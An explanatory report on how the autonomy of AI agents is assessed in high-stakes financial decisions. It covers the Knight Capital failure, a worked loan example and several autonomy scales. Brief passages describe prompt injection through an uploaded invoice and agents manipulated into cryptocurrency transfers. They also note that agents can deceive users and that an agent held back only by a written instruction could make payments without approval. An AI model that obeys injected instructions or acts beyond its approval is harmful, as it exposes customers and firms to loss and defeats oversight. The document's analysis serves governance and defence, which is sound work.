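# How the autonomy of AI agents is assessed in high-stakes financial decisions

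## What is an AI agent, and which financial decisions are high-stakes?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps and acts through other software. Banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies use agents to answer customers, write code, look for fraud and do back-office work, and some are piloting them in payments. Financial decisions can cost a firm a lot of money or determine whether a family gets a mortgage. Firms and their supervisors therefore want to know how autonomous an agent is, meaning how far it decides and acts without a person's direction or approval.

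An AI agent's autonomy is easy to misjudge because the term can refer to what the agent is able to do, what its owner permits it to do, or what it actually decides alone. An agent with access to a payment system can send any amount the system can process, but the bank may permit it to send no more than £500. An agent with no permission to make payments may still decide who gets paid if the clerk who approves its proposals has stopped reading them.

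### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. It takes in text and returns text. If a loan officer asks it whether a customer can afford a loan, it cannot open the customer's file, so it answers from the question and what it learned in training.

A tool is a function the model can call to read data, calculate, or change something outside itself, such as one that looks up a balance or one that sends a payment. The model writes a short request that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary program code makes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this loop, ReAct (short for "reason and act"), in which the model works out its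 next step before each call.

Suppose a bank gives an agent the goal of preparing a small firm's loan application. The agent requests twelve months of bank statements and finds that income fell by half in March. Without being told to, it then requests the March invoices and finds that one large customer paid six weeks late. It reruns the affordability calculation with the late payment assigned to its proper month and drafts a recommendation to lend. The agent is only repeating a cycle in which it gathers information, acts, observes the result and chooses again. Its tools and permissions fix its action space, the set of actions it can take. Planning means breaking the goal into steps and revising them as results come in. It adds to autonomy in a different way, by determining which of those actions the agent tries.

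People use the word "agent" more loosely outside the technical literature. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, complained in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that "agentic AI" had no consistent definition. In *The Mills Review*, a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) found that people were applying the label to old rule-based workflows with little autonomy.

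Definitions also disagree about independence. The glossary in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) requires only that a system can run complex workflows "without continuous human intervention". A June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, describes systems that execute complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. An agent that must stop for a signature before every payment meets the first definition but arguably not the second. Both definitions include autonomy, which makes it awkward to measure. It is cleaner to define an agent by its parts (a language model, tools and a loop) and assess its autonomy separately.

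### The four stages of a decision

A financial decision has four stages: information, recommendation, approval and execution. For a loan, these are the applicant's file, the underwriter's proposal, the sign-off and the transfer of the money. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides an agent into four similar layers, which are data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. The last layer includes both the approval workflow and the systems that place the order. Approval and execution have to be assessed separately when judging autonomy, because a machine can do either without the other.

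A machine can take over any one stage and leave the rest to people. An agent may collect the statements and invoices while a loan officer does everything else. A credit model may score the applicant for an officer who then decides. A fund manager may decide to sell a million shares and leave an algorithm to split the order into small pieces and send them to the market. Approval can be automated too. When a clerk enters a supplier's payment and a program releases it because the sum is under £1,000, the program is applying a rule that a person approved once, and no person approves the individual payment.

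Gong writes the gap between proposing and doing as a function. Without its subscripts, it reads

$$q = \Lambda(D; A, S)$$

where $D$ is the agent's proposal and $q$ is the action that reaches the market. $A$ is how far the agent can act without approval, and $S$ is how well people can reconstruct and interrupt what it does, both on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Lambda$ stands for the firm's limits, checks and sign-offs. Gong does not give it a form, so the equation predicts nothing by itself. It does make one thing plain: two banks can run the same model, get the same proposal to sell, and do quite different things with it. A test of the model's ability tells an assessor about $D$ only.

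In Britain, agents seem to stay mostly in the first two stages. A 2026 survey of firms by the Bank of England and the FCA found that most agents in use recommended actions that people then decided on and carried out, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The detailed answers came from 105 firms and, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions, describe only those firms. They also cover only agents, not the older software that still executes trades and payments.

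### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes if an error in it would be costly, hard to reverse, or legally significant for a person or firm. It is also high-stakes if an error would spread to other firms, because people who had no part in the decision would then bear the cost.

Size of loss is the easiest criterion to write into a rule. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that the FSB's draft guidance proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. But a threshold on each transaction doesn't limit the total. With a £100 threshold, an agent could make ten thousand payments of £90, totalling £900,000, without approval.

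Mills expects firms to automate more where tasks are routine and easy to undo, and to keep stronger controls where actions are high in value or matter to the customer's outcome. How quickly a mistake can be corrected matters as much as the formal right to a correction. Customers are hardly worse off if a bank refunds a wrong fee a week later, but they may lose the house they wanted to buy if a mortgage offer arrives a month late.

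A decision has legal effect on a person when it changes what that person owns, owes or can claim. Mills's examples of consequential decisions are whether to extend credit, pay a claim or uphold a complaint. In such cases a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, which is hard when its model can give different answers to similar questions.

How far harm spreads is harder to see, because no single decision reveals it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a stressed market, as CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reported. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a forum of officials and firms noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated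 failures between firms "even where the underlying AI models differ".

Gong proposes a measure for this, the average correlation between the executed actions of $N$ market participants:

$$\rho = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{corr}(q_i, q_j)$$

The value of $\rho$ is the mean over all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of participants, and a value near 1 means that everyone is buying and selling together. The formula counts only actions, not proposals. A hundred agents that all propose selling do not move the price until a person or a rule approves the orders. Gong offers $\rho$ as part of a stylised model and has not calibrated the model to market data.

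Five familiar decisions come out very differently on these tests.

| Decision | Size of loss | Reversal | Legal effect on a person | Spread to other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Small for the lender, often large for the applicant | The lender can reconsider, perhaps too late | Denies access to credit | Low, unless many lenders rely on one model |
| Placing a trade | Anything from trivial to ruinous | Only by trading back at the market's price | Usually indirect | High when many firms act on one signal |
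| Sending a payment | Up to the full amount | Hard once the recipient has moved the money | Changes what the payer owns or owes | Low for one payment, higher if a shared system fails |
| Denying an insurance claim | Up to the value of the claim | Possible on complaint, but the delay does harm | Determines what the policyholder receives | Usually low |
| Closing a money-laundering alert | Hard to know at the time | Hard once the money has moved on | Little if closed; an investigation may restrict the customer's account | The money may pass to the next bank |

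Whether the loan refusal is high-stakes depends on whose loss one counts. A lender that wrongly turns someone down forgoes some interest and may never learn of the mistake, because an applicant without a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. The applicant bears nearly all the harm. A firm that ranked decisions by its own losses would put refusals near the bottom. Firms do rate their systems for materiality, the harm that a system's failure could do to the firm or its customers, and a good rating should include the harm to applicants. But the rating covers the whole system, and one system can make both minor and serious decisions.

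Money-laundering alerts are also easy to underrate because an agent that is only allowed to clear false alarms still both approves and executes each closure. An alert flags a transaction, which must then be either closed or passed on for investigation. Passing it on brings a person into the case, but closing it usually ends the matter, so wrongly closed alerts are the agent's hardest mistakes to find.

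### Automation without autonomy

Machines made financial decisions long before language models. Automation is the carrying out of a task or decision by a machine, whether by fixed rules or by an agent, and a credit scorecard is a good example of the first sort. A simple one uses logistic regression, an early statistical method, to estimate the probability $p$ that an applicant will default:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

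The $x$ terms are facts about the applicant, such as income and missed payments, and the weights $b$ come from the records of past loans. The lender sets a cut-off, say 5%, and refuses anyone above it. All four stages can run in under a second with nobody present. The decision is almost wholly automated, but the program has almost no autonomy, because it applies the same formula to every applicant and cannot request another document or change the steps it follows.

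To score applicants, a lender may have no reason to want more than a model made of decision trees and trained on repayment history. Asaad (2026) points out in *Evolution of Financial AI* that such a model may outperform a language model at this task.

Conventional trading algorithms belong with the scorecard because they execute a strategy that people fixed in advance. Aldridge and colleagues exclude them from their survey of agents for that reason. The distinction is imprecise, since some trading systems adjust their behaviour by trial and reward without any language model. Conversely, an agent may spend hours investigating a company, choosing its own steps, and still be unable to spend any money without a signature. It has a good deal of autonomy over the information and the recommendation, but the firm has automated neither the approval nor the execution.

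### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A system with almost no autonomy can do great harm. Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to trading venues to fill them. The customers had already decided what to buy and sell, so the router automated only the execution.

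*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Securities and Exchange Commission order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the firm's 2012 loss back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

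On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg with no counter to stop it. From 212 small customer orders, the router produced over 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with an unwanted net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position (a bet on falling prices) of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they would have had, and some got better ones. The damage came from the number of child orders, few of which can have looked high-stakes on their own.

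Human monitoring did not stop the error at Knight. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff then saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the flow of orders and did not appear on the monitoring screen. While trying to fix the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

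Power Peg had no goal or plan. Knight lacked simple controls: a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, a firm-wide cap that cut off trading automatically, and a procedure for halting the system. A firm needs these just as much when an agent sends the orders, but an agent's errors may be more varied. Power Peg repeated one mistake millions of times, and a single count would have exposed it. The FSB warned in its final guidance of October 2026 that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, and their capabilities can change when they gain new tools, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reported. A cap on total exposure would still limit the loss from such an agent, but a check written for one known fault might never be triggered.

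## What do planning and access to tools add to an agent's autonomy?

Planning and access to tools are separate properties. Knight's router, for example, could send millions of orders to the market but did not plan its own steps. Neither property determines whether a person has to approve an action before it happens.

In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) distinguishes between an agent's autonomy, goal complexity and action space. Autonomy depends on how people have configured the system. Goal complexity is the ability to plan towards a high-level objective over a long period. It depends on the language model, how much text the model can take in at once, and any memory carried from one session to the next. The action space, the set of actions the agent can take, depends on its tools.

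Configuration here means the settings that determine when an agent must stop and ask its user. Voice assistants such as Alexa ask at most steps. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can carry out many steps from a single prompt if its user chooses that setting. The user can change the setting back in seconds without altering the model or the tools.

An agent's action space can be wider than its list of tools suggests. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated tool, but Stein points out that it can also reach them through a web browser if it has the login details, or by running code if it has the access keys. Similarly, if a bank withholds a payment tool from its agent but gives it a browser logged in to the payments website, the agent can still make payments.

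Strictly speaking, planning and tools don't add to an agent's autonomy, but they determine how much that autonomy matters. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. The agent is highly autonomous because it can run all day without supervision, but it can only do arithmetic.

### A request for £40,000

A bank might use an agent to handle credit requests from small businesses. The agent can read account statements, credit reports and uploaded documents, run calculations, send messages to the applicant, and write to the case file. It cannot lend money itself. A loan officer approves or refuses each request, and an ordinary payment program sends the money after approval.

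A bakery asks for £40,000 over four years to replace its oven. At 9% a year, charged monthly, the repayment in pounds is

$$M = \frac{40{,}000 \times 0.0075}{1 - 1.0075^{-48}} \approx 995$$

The bank lends only if a firm's monthly cash surplus is at least 1.25 times the repayment. The request then goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the application and writes a plan: get twelve months of statements, get a credit report, test affordability.
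2. It finds nothing wrong in the credit report. The statements show an average surplus of £1,150 a month.
3. It divides £1,150 by £995 and gets 1.16, which fails the bank's test.
4. It goes back to the statements to find out why the surplus is low, notices a £3,000 payment to an engineering firm, and asks the bakery's owner for the invoice.
5. The owner uploads the invoice two days later. It is for repairs to the old oven. The agent treats this as a cost that the new oven will remove, which adds £250 a month to the surplus and raises the ratio to 1.41.
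6. It drafts a credit memorandum, the document that makes the case for a loan, recommends approval and puts the file in the officer's queue.
7. The officer approves, and the payment program sends £40,000.

The loan depends on step 5, an adjustment that bankers call an add-back. A sceptical officer might object that new ovens break down too, but is unlikely to do so unless the memorandum shows the ratio both with and without the £3,000. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) makes the general point that AI may influence risk ratings, pricing and collateral requirements, and that much of its work is finished before the credit committee meets.

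Banks already use software for most of these steps. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists several uses of generative AI in lending, including extracting figures from tax forms and bank statements, spotting missing information and drafting credit memoranda. The State Bank of India is piloting an agent for corporate customers that reads documents, fills in the bank's loan systems and analyses risk, according to Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026). The loans in that headline went through a separate business rule engine that combines tax filings, account data and credit scores.

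### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the bank removes the agent's freedom to plan by having a programmer fix the sequence of steps, so that the agent always fetches the statements, calculates the ratio and writes the memorandum. The model still reads documents and drafts text, and the tools and the officer stay the same. The agent now stops once it has calculated the ratio of 1.16 and recommends refusal, and the bank learns about the old oven only if the officer thinks to ask. Planning had let the agent choose which evidence the bank considered, which in this case reversed the recommendation. It had also given the agent more chances to make mistakes, since a misreading at one step can affect all the later ones.

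If the bank restores planning but makes the tools read-only, the agent can still find the £3,000 payment and work out that it matters. It cannot contact the owner or edit the case file, so the officer has to request the invoice and write up the case. Stein notes that an agent limited to reasoning tools can still deceive its users, even though it cannot act itself. An officer who pastes the agent's answer into the file lets the agent decide the recommendation.

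When the original agent is given a tool that sends payments but still needs the officer's approval, the effect depends on what enforces that approval. If the payment system rejects any transfer without the officer's recorded sign-off, the agent gains control over little more than the timing. If the only barrier is a written instruction to wait for the officer, the agent can pay out £40,000 without permission.

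A payment tool also makes the agent a more attractive target. The bakery's invoice comes from outside the bank, and an attacker could hide instructions in a similar document, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent would read those instructions through its document tools, but it could carry them out only if it also had a tool for taking actions. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

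*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests capping the value of payments from accounts that agents control, or restricting their purpose. The bakery's bank could limit the tool to £40,000 and to the oven supplier's account. The post also argues that withdrawing access to payment systems could serve as a kill switch, because AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. That seems too strong for lending, where an agent could wrongly turn down a thousand bakeries without using a payment system.

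The last change removes both the payment tool and the officer, so the payment program acts directly on the agent's recommendation. The agent has no new tool and plans no better than before, but it now decides whether the bakery gets the money. It also decides every refusal, and perhaps nobody reviews those. This change in configuration gives the agent more autonomy than the payment tool did.

The changes also interact. Without the officer, the version with fixed steps would be close to a credit scorecard, because the agent would decide little beyond how to read the documents. The version that plans could decide that a firm that failed the affordability test had actually passed, and nobody would check that decision.

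### Which tools developers give to agents

A bank can list the tools its own agents have, but nobody can list the tools agents have across the whole economy. Stein has counted those that developers publish openly using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending cryptocurrency.

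Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After discarding duplicates, unpopular entries and pages that were not servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into those that read data (perception tools), those that analyse it (reasoning tools) and those that change something outside the agent (action tools).

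Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over those 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools available, so developers were downloading them out of proportion to their number. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. This may matter more to a bank than the overall rise, because it is hard to predict what an agent with a browser can reach.

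These percentages are a less reliable measure of use than they seem, because they count downloads, and a downloaded server may be called a million times or never. The figures leave out cached copies and tools that run on remote computers, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. Each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it, so a server with one reading tool and nine action tools raises the action share even if developers install it only for reading. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying a few of them could shift the result. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

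Software and IT tools make up 67% of all the tools, and servers that mainly host them get 90% of the downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for only 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads.

Stein matched each action tool to an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that includes a survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools belonged to occupations with middling scores, such as computer systems administration, but high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern predicted. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, names financial services agents, accountants and financial managers.

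The finding is weaker than it sounds because the curve used for the prediction explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so being above it is not very remarkable. The score also applies to the occupation rather than the task, so a tool that tidies a spreadsheet would count as high-stakes if the model assigned it to financial managers. Stein found that tools in high-stakes occupations typically support the less consequential parts of the work.

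Payment tools are more relevant to financial decisions. Stein counted 47 servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That is roughly a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,888 to 177,000. Payment servers therefore seem to have grown only about as fast as tools overall. They are still a concern because many of them handle cryptocurrency, and those transfers may be impossible to reverse.

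Stein grades payment servers from 0 to 4 on "payment autonomy". A server that only displays payments gets 1, one that creates a payment request gets 2, one that pays through a company such as PayPal gets 3, and one that pays directly, for instance on a blockchain, gets 4. By Stein's definitions, the scale mostly measures action space, so an agent connected to a server graded 4 may still have to ask a person before every transfer.

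People checked samples of the model's labels without seeing its answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, 83% on payments, and 72% on whether a server is general-purpose. Raw agreement can flatter a label, because people who nearly always answer "not a payment server" will often agree by luck. Stein therefore also reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

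$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.7 for reading, reasoning or acting, 0.42 for payments and 0.3 for general-purpose servers. The label behind the rise in action tools is therefore fairly reliable, while the count of payment servers is less reliable and the figures on general-purpose tools are the least reliable.

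For banks, the largest gap in the count is private tools. Griffin Bank publishes MCP tools, but a bank has little reason to publish the tool it uses to release loans. The count is therefore a lower bound on what agents can do and a poor guide to what they do inside financial firms.

Records of actual tool calls provide limited evidence of how agents use their tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and every other field, including finance, for no more than a few per cent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A language model assigned these labels, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades its models ordered were real or whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.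 Still, irreversible actions were rare in these records even as the number of publicly available payment tools was growing fast.

### Design choice or result of capability

Stein treats autonomy as a matter of configuration, and Feng and colleagues defend that view. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. To show that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, they describe five ways of running one with the same model, tools, computer and research request. Only the user's role changes, from directing all the work to only being able to watch the agent or switch it off. The bakery example supports this view, because the bank could make its agent more autonomous by removing the loan officer, without improving the model.

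They accept that capability influences autonomy, and the test they propose depends on it. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Suppose the credit agent, working alone, prepares 95% of test files correctly, and the threshold is 90%. It gets the top level, although in the bank it cannot lend any money without an officer. With a worse model and the same design, it would get a lower level. The test measures how much independence the agent could be trusted with, which a bank needs to know, but not how much independence the bank has granted.

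The opposing view is that firms will grant agents more autonomy as they improve, even though designers could in principle choose otherwise. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told central bankers that relying on a person to check every action is "unlikely to be realistic". Consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves, but technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the payments too. In trading, firms also mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden thought this could change quickly. The opposing view is a forecast, though the work on payments gives it some support.

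The best measurements of how people give agents autonomy come from programming. Anthropic recorded how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which reflects the most ambitious uses, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across the release of new models, whereas Anthropic would have expected sharp jumps if capability alone were responsible. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

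That is good evidence against a mechanical link between capability and autonomy, but much weaker evidence that capability doesn't matter. People find out what a new model can do by using it, so the effect of a sudden improvement on autonomy would be spread over weeks, and experience builds trust only if the agent usually succeeds. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The two trends could have a common cause, but they are what one would expect if people delegate more to agents that fail less.

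Later evidence supports this, but only indirectly. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026, which suggests that people were handing over more substantial work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made an automated check, rather than approval of each action, the default for many users, partly so that models built for long tasks could run for hours.

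A programmer can switch off approvals without anyone's permission, but a loan officer at a bank would normally need a change in credit policy. Firms that deploy agents also seem to be cautious. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of deployers typically let their agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents acting as supervised assistants and tightly limited executors. Breeden could still be right, because limits that suit today's agents may look expensive once the agents improve.

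A more serious weakness of the design view is that a bank can give an agent influence over its lending without deciding to. Legal 500 observes that AI tools often start to rate and benchmark corporate borrowers without anyone having formally added them to the credit policy or the bank's inventory of models, though it gives no figures for how often.

Greater capability can also raise an agent's effective autonomy, the share of outcomes it actually decides, even when its permissions stay the same. If the credit agent's memoranda are right month after month, the officer has less and less reason to look for the £3,000 add-back. A better model may also be able to operate systems through a browser that the old one could not, so the same tool gives it a larger action space.

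Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the model, tools or environment changes. Replacing the model would therefore require renewal even if the agent kept the same browser. Renewal would not be required when an officer stops reading the files, so the bank would have to detect this itself by checking how long officers spend on each file and how often they disagree with the agent.

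## What scales are used to grade an agent's autonomy?

A certificate that caps an agent's autonomy needs a set of levels. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, so firms have a more immediate use for such levels. Engineers have long graded the autonomy of other machines. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment.

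Four recent scales apply to agents in finance. Two grade how a person and an agent share the whole job, and the other two focus on who makes and carries out the final decision.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user still has to do, so they name their five levels after the user's role.

1. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it.
2. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent, and can edit its work or take it over at any point.
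3. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences to an agent that plans and does most of the work. The consultant can ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
5. An *observer* can read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off switch, and can do nothing else.

*The Mills Review* uses the same five names, which Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* traces to Feng and colleagues' essay, but summaries of the review describe the consultant level differently. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes it much as Feng and colleagues do, with the AI leading and a human giving guidance. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* and Slaughter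 and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* both say the AI recommends at this level, which makes the AI sound like the consultant. A bank whose agent recommends loans for an officer to sign off could therefore reasonably classify the agent as level 3 using TLT's description or level 4 using Skadden's.

The observer's role has also changed. Freshfields (2026) describes Mills's observer as monitoring an AI that acts continuously within boundaries set in advance. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the scale for regulated work and let the observer intervene. This matters to a bank because an employee can then block one suspicious payment instead of having to stop them all.

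It can also be unclear who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the bakery's case, that might be the owner, who approves nothing. The user can also be another AI agent. An agent at the approver level may therefore have no human approver, so a bank that reports this level should name the person who approves.

### Levels borrowed from self-driving cars

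*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. At A.0, a system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. At A.1 it automates one task, and at A.2 it automates several while the principal stays ready to take control. An A.3 system does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 system does everything alone in certain circumstances and is overseen by the principal in all others, and an A.5 system has no oversight. The paper places ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 and Waymo's driverless cars at A.4.

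The analogy with driving is weaker in finance because a driver can take back the wheel mid-journey, but a loan officer can't take over a payment that has already been sent.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil argue more generally, in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), that scales of this kind often combine what a system can do with what its owner permits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions seem to have this problem. If the credit agent could handle ordinary loans alone but the bank requires an officer to be involved, its ability suggests A.4 and its permissions suggest A.3.

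Zheng and colleagues use two scales instead. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5:

- A1: a person calls the agent for a single task.
- A2: the agent advises and people act.
- A3: the agent acts under supervision.
- A4: the agent pursues a goal without step-by-step approval.
- A5: the agent runs within policies that people set beforehand.

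An agent's capability sets the highest permission level that reviewers may consider, and they lower that level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. The credit agent would probably rate C4 for capability and A2 for permission in lending.

Separating capability from autonomy is a clear improvement, but the cap on autonomy doesn't fit finance very well. A credit scorecard would be rated C1, for which the highest allowed autonomy level is A1, yet lenders can let one decide alone because it is simple and predictable. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may warrant more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of caps doesn't allow this.

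### Authority over the final decision

The Bank of England and the FCA sorted agents into four levels of autonomy for the survey behind the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) describes these levels.

1. *Decision support*: the agent recommends, while people decide and carry out the decision, as Lewis Silkin explains.
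2. *Constrained execution*: the agent carries out actions within predefined rules.
3. *Conditional autonomy*: the agent acts, but a person has to approve certain actions.
4. *Broad autonomy*: the agent initiates and executes actions with limited human involvement in real time.

The steps make sense as a ranking of how much discretion the agent has. If they ranked human control instead, the second and third steps would swap places, because an agent at the third step must sometimes ask for permission, while an agent at the second may never have to.

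They also differ from the regulators' earlier categories. In 2024 the regulators classed AI uses as semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The top category accounted for 2% of AI uses in the 2024 survey and 2% of firms in the 2026 survey, so the two figures measure different things.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, also has four levels, and applies them to five kinds of financial work.

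| Work | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute and adapt |
| Wealth management | Find information | Recommend an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance alone |
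| Compliance (money laundering) | Retrieve evidence | Recommend what to do with an alert | Close or escalate it | Monitor and act |
| Settlement between agents | Match records | Propose terms | Submit the settlement | Negotiate and settle |

Han's purpose is to work out how much evidence a firm must keep. If an agent only summarises an applicant's file, the lender has to explain a person's decision. If the same agent can refuse the loan, the lender has to be able to explain and reconstruct what the agent did, perhaps six months later. Han calls any shortfall the verifiability gap. Without its subscripts, the definition is

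$$G = \max(0,\ \rho(A) - V)$$

where $A$ is the authority the agent exercised, $\rho(A)$ is the verification this requires, and $V$ is the verification that the retained evidence allows. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine update to the model moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal. The formula is less useful than the example, because a subtraction needs a common unit and four named levels do not supply one.

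### The credit agent on all four scales

The credit agent that handled the bakery's £40,000 request can be graded in each of the versions already described.

| Version of the agent | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bank of England and FCA | Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed steps; officer decides | Approver (4 of 5) | A.3 | Decision support (1 of 4) | Recommend (2 of 4) |
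| Plans its own steps; officer decides | Approver | A.3 | Decision support | Recommend |
| Also has a payment tool; officer must approve | Approver | A.3 | Conditional autonomy (3 of 4) | Act with approval (3 of 4) |
| No officer; payment program follows the agent's recommendation | Observer (5 of 5) | A.4 | Constrained execution or broad autonomy | Act autonomously (4 of 4) |

The original agent, in the second row, is at the second-highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale but the lowest on the Bank and the FCA's. Feng and colleagues count all the work the agent does before the officer gets involved, including deciding to ask for the invoice, whereas the Bank and the FCA consider only who makes and carries out the loan decision. Both grades are correct, so a bank could truthfully call this agent either highly autonomous or mere decision support, and would probably choose whichever description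 suited its audience.

Adding the payment tool changes the grade only on the two scales concerned with final decisions. Feng and colleagues' grade stays the same because the officer's role hasn't changed.

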